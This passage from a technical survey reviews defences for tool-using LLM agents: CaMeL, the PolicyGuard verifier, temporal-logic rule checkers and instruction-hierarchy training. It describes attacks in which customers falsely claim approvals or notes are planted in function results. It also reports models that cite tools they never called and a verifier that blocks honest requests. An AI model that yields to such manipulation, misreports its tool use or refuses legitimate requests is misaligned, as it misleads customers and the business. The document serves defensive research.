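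CaMeL, a 2025 design, separates the user's request from outside text more strictly. As Tallam and Miller (2025) explain in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, one model reads the user's request and writes a plan, while another handles untrusted content. Every value carries a label showing its source, and code checks the labels before a function runs. A forged payment record on a web page would therefore have little chance of changing the plan. In He and colleagues' tests, CaMeL also stopped every fixed attack, but it reduced performance on ordinary tasks by about 20% and used about five times as many tokens as an undefended agent.

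The customer's message goes straight to the planning model, because CaMeL assumes it is benign. A customer who claims the pricing system is out of date could therefore get a plan with no call to `build_quote`. The label check would have nothing to act on, and CaMeL doesn't inspect the final answer.

Tallam and Miller propose filling both gaps by screening the first message and auditing every reply. The screen checks for suspicious links, phrases that try to override instructions, and statistically odd text, so a polite claim about a manager's approval would pass. The audit is more promising because it also checks for contradictions with the business task. They don't report testing either method against attacks.

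### A verifier that reads the dialogue

PolicyGuard, the verifier that Kang and colleagues built, starts from the company's rules, so it doesn't depend on an honest customer. It is a second language model that checks any call the agent proposes that would change something, such as a booking or a cancellation, before the call reaches the company's functions. It receives the proposed call, the written policy, a checklist for that function and the conversation so far, including the results of earlier lookups. It marks each checklist item as met or not met, then passes or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it tells the agent in a few sentences which step is missing, and the agent can try again.

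The verifier needs the conversation because a call such as `place_order` doesn't show where its total came from. Kang and colleagues count 29 of the 43 rules in the τ²-bench airline policy as dependent on the dialogue or an earlier lookup. When they hid the dialogue from one version of the verifier, the agent's success rate on runs that required a change fell from 26% to 0% (0 of 104).

The table shows the share of airline tasks that each agent got right in all four attempts. The verifier ran on the same model as the agent.

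| Agent | All 50 tasks, alone | All 50 tasks, with PolicyGuard | 24 tasks to refuse, alone | 24 tasks to refuse, with PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 78% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 60% | 75% | 100% |

Most of the gain came from refusing forbidden requests. On the 26 tasks that required a change, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved, from 50% to 58%. An independent verifier also did better than self-review by the agent. When GPT-5.4 reviewed its own calls with the same policy and checklist, its overall score rose only to 50%.

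Kang and colleagues also measured skipped lookups directly. On tasks that required a change, 14.7% of the changes Claude Sonnet 4.6 made without PolicyGuard lacked a lookup that should have come first. PolicyGuard reduced this share to 4.2%. For GPT-5.4, the share fell only from 33.8% to 29.1%. A verifier can therefore catch a missing call when a later call triggers a check.

### Three attacks on PolicyGuard

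The researchers tried three attacks with GPT-5.4 on the 24 tasks that the agent should refuse. In the first, the simulated customer said that a supervisor had already approved the request by phone, and resisted further checks. In the second, the customer claimed to have verified their identity and confirmed everything earlier in the session. In the third, the researchers added a note to the results of two lookups, saying that an administrator had approved the request in advance. The table counts the tasks that the agent handled correctly all four times.

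| Attack | GPT-5.4 alone | With PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Claimed supervisor approval | 18 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Claimed earlier verification | 17 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Altered function output | 16 of 24 | 22 of 24 |

PolicyGuard kept its lead, although it completed three fewer tasks when the customer claimed an approval, a story close to the shop customer's. Kang and colleagues credit an instruction in the verifier's prompt to trust only values that function results confirm, not what the customer says. That instruction can't help when the function result itself contains the false information. With the altered output, a change still reached the booking system in 2 of 96 runs, compared with 11 of 96 without the verifier. The planted note caused neither change, but Kang and colleagues warn that this result applies only to the note they tested.

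The verifier can also accept a mistaken claim from the agent. In one case, the agent wrote that a gift card with a $200 balance would cover a $192 fare difference, and the verifier passed the call. The booking system then refused it because the balance was too low. A shop's verifier could make the same mistake if the assistant showed its working for £86.40, because the arithmetic is correct.

The extra caution sometimes blocks honest customers' requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed one task every time on its own but only once in four attempts with PolicyGuard. In that task, the verifier blocked a change because the customer agreed in a full sentence instead of the single word "yes".

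The extra model calls cost about 1 to 2 cents per task. The delay is a bigger problem. PolicyGuard added an average of 13 seconds per task for GPT-5.4, 19 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 45 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Using the smaller GPT-5.4-mini as GPT-5.4's verifier removed almost all of the added delay, but the overall score fell from 58% to 52%.

### When the agent simply replies with a price

PolicyGuard would do nothing if the assistant told the customer that three items cost £86.40. In outline, its code handles each message from the agent like this:

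```
if the message contains no function call:      deliver it
if it only calls functions that look things up: run them
otherwise:                                      ask the verifier
```

The false price gets through at the first line. `build_quote` changes nothing, so even a genuine call to it would get through unchecked at the second line. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, giving the example of an agent that promises a refund without calling the function that issues it.

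The verifier could catch the missing `build_quote` call if the model later called `place_order`, since that call changes state. If the checklist for `place_order` required a matching result from `build_quote`, the verifier could detect that the conversation has none and block the order. PolicyGuard could therefore protect the shop's money in that host, but it wouldn't prevent a dispute over the price shown on the screen.

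The shop would have to check every plain-text reply to catch the false price itself. Kang and colleagues suggest this as an option for companies that need wider coverage. PolicyGuard made about 1.3 verifier calls per task with GPT-5.4. Checking every reply would require several times as many, and each call would delay the customer's answer.

A language model can find prices in a reply better than code that searches for amounts, because it can recognise "a fifth of the usual price" as a price. It should then look for the pricing result in the host's log, not in the reply, because a reply can cite a tool that never ran. In *ToolFailBench* (2026), two models, GLM-4-9B and Mistral-7B, executed no function calls on tasks that needed them, yet several of their answers named a tool as the source and gave plausible figures. Mistral may have attempted calls that the test software failed to read, but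 a customer would have seen the same kind of answer.

The verifier would still read text that the customer has influenced, so a customer might manipulate it too. The shop can reduce this risk by giving the verifier only the reply and the log. But then the verifier can't determine which price "yes, that price is fine" refers to, because the price is in the customer's message.

### Rules over the record of calls

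If the log records every reply as well as every call, ordinary code can check the order of events. Linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences, makes such rules precise. Let $s$ be true at a step where the host shows a price, and $r$ at a step where `build_quote` returns a total. "Every price shown is preceded by a pricing result" becomes

$$G\,(s \rightarrow O\,r)$$

$G$ means "at every step" and $O$ means "at this step or some earlier one". The arrow means "if the left side is true, the right side must be true too".

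This version would accept a reply of £86.40 after `build_quote` had returned £388.80. The rule can require the same amount $x$ in both places:

$$\text{for every amount } x:\quad G\,(s(x) \rightarrow O\,r(x))$$

| What happens | Any earlier result | Same amount |
|---|---|---|
| `build_quote` returns £388.80, and the reply gives £388.80 | Rule holds | Rule holds |
| The reply gives £86.40 without a call | Rule broken | Rule broken |
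| `build_quote` returns £388.80, but the reply gives £86.40 | Rule holds | Rule broken |
| The customer asks for a price and gets no figure | Rule holds | Rule holds |

Like the monitor in the previous section, a full version would also have to match the item and the quantity. The rule holds in the last row because it can't force a call.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this kind of logic to judge agents in *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks*. Their program checks whether each basic statement, such as "the agent called this function", is true at each step of a finished run. It then passes the results to a model checker, a program that tests whether a sequence obeys a formula. The same run always gets the same verdict, which is not guaranteed when a language model is the judge.

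A shop could write one of its rules in their notation as `G (call[name] = place_order -> O return[name] = build_quote)`. It couldn't write the rule about prices shown, because the notation has terms for calls, results and the state of the computer but none for messages to the user. To check that rule, the shop would have to add those messages to the record as separate events.

Because the checker works only on finished runs, it can also apply a rule that a live monitor can't enforce. The formula $F\,r$, where $F$ means "at some step", is false if `build_quote` never returned a result. A shop could run this check each night on the conversations in which customers asked for a price, including those that ended without one. The check would find skipped calls too late to prevent them, and the shop would still need a reliable way to identify those conversations.

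Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, apply such rules while the agent is working. Their system, Agent-C, has a `before` rule that names a call, an earlier call that must precede it, and conditions on the earlier result. For the shop, it would look roughly like this:

```
before(place_order(item, quantity, total), True,
       f: build_quote(item, quantity, discount=.*),
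       output(f) == total)
```

In their example, the agent may open an order only after looking up the customer by email, and that customer must own the order.

Agent-C translates the rules into logical formulas and checks each call against them while the model is still writing it. If a call would break a rule, the system makes an open model go back and write something else. Commercial models don't expose enough of their internals for this, so it asks them for a whole new call. On customer-service tasks from τ-bench, compliance with the rules rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The agents also completed slightly more tasks, which suggests that the rules steered them towards steps they would otherwise have missed.

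Agent-C also needs a proposed call to check, so it would allow the £86.40 reply. A shop could avoid this by making replies a function too, as Prakash's shopping assistant does. A `before` rule could then guard a function that shows prices, if the model had no other way to send free text.

The 100% figure means that the agent followed the rules as written, but the rules themselves also have to be correct. Kamath and colleagues found that strong models can translate a written policy into their notation, but the translation can contain errors or omissions. When Kang and colleagues checked the airline checklist that GPT-5.4 had generated for PolicyGuard, 34 of the 43 rules were exact, eight were partly right and one was missing. The checklist also gave some passengers three free bags when the policy gave them four.

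### Training models to put the developer first

A verifier adds a second opinion, whereas training tries to make the model itself harder to talk out of a call. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to keep more strictly to the usual ranking of developer, user and function results, with OpenAI's own instructions above them all. They define the ranking step by step. Let $B_0$ be all possible replies and $C_i$ the replies that satisfy the instructions from source $i$. Then

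$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some reply is in both} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The shop's rule requires the totals in the model's replies to come from `build_quote`. No reply can follow both that rule and the customer's demand that the model do the sum itself, so the model should ignore the demand. As with the forged payment record, the ranking helps less against a false claim that `build_quote` has already run.

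During training, an attacking model wrote messages to make GPT-5-Mini break a higher-ranked rule, saw whether they worked and revised them. A short program graded each reply. In separate tests of conflicts between developer and user, the share of correct replies rose from 83% to 95%. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models, with a bounty for success. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. When a second copy of the trained model inspected every reply, the figure fell to 7.1%, which is some evidence for checking replies as well as calls. The training also lowered the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat from 71% to 66%.

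These figures measure control over the content of a reply. In the training tasks, the model had to include a certain word, write valid JSON or keep a PIN secret, and none of the listed tasks required a function call.

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) is closer to the shop's problem. It tested 32 model configurations on conflicts between instructions of different rank. In conflicts between the system prompt and the user, the rules about functions only forbade calls. The models obeyed a ban on all calls just 53.2% of the time, so many were too willing to call functions rather than too reluctant.

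Another test did measure whether text planted in a function result could suppress a call that the user's task required. The models resisted 63.9% of the time on average, but they varied widely, and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every planted instruction in the benchmark. The attacker in this test was again a third party. A customer might have more success, because a customer's message has higher priority than a function result.

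McCauley and colleagues also found that stronger wording in the system prompt, including an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule, raised average compliance in direct conflicts from 78.3% to 93.2%. A shop could add a line like that to its rule about `build_quote`, though the gain for a required call may differ.

Training on difficult requests instead aims to reduce a model's function-calling errors. Guo, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weaknesses in Function Call Models via Reinforcement Learning*, trained one model to reword requests so that a second model would get the function call wrong. A third model rejected any rewording that no longer asked for the original function. The researchers then trained the second model on its failures and repeated the process once.

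The attacks here are awkward but honest requests, and the test was BFCL, a function-calling benchmark that measures accuracy rather than resistance to injection. After training, accuracy rose from 39.3% to 44.2% for the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, but fell from 55.6% to 52.9% for the largest, Qwen3-8B. On the questions that test whether a model recognises that a function is relevant, Qwen3-8B fell from 94.4% to 88.9% and Qwen3-4B from 100% to 88.9%. Each of these drops amounts to only one or two questions, but the results don't suggest that the training makes larger models less likely to skip a call.

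The two training methods could be combined. An attacking model could play customers who lie about approvals and earlier quotes, and the grader would need only a few lines of code to check whether the reply contained a call to `build_quote`.
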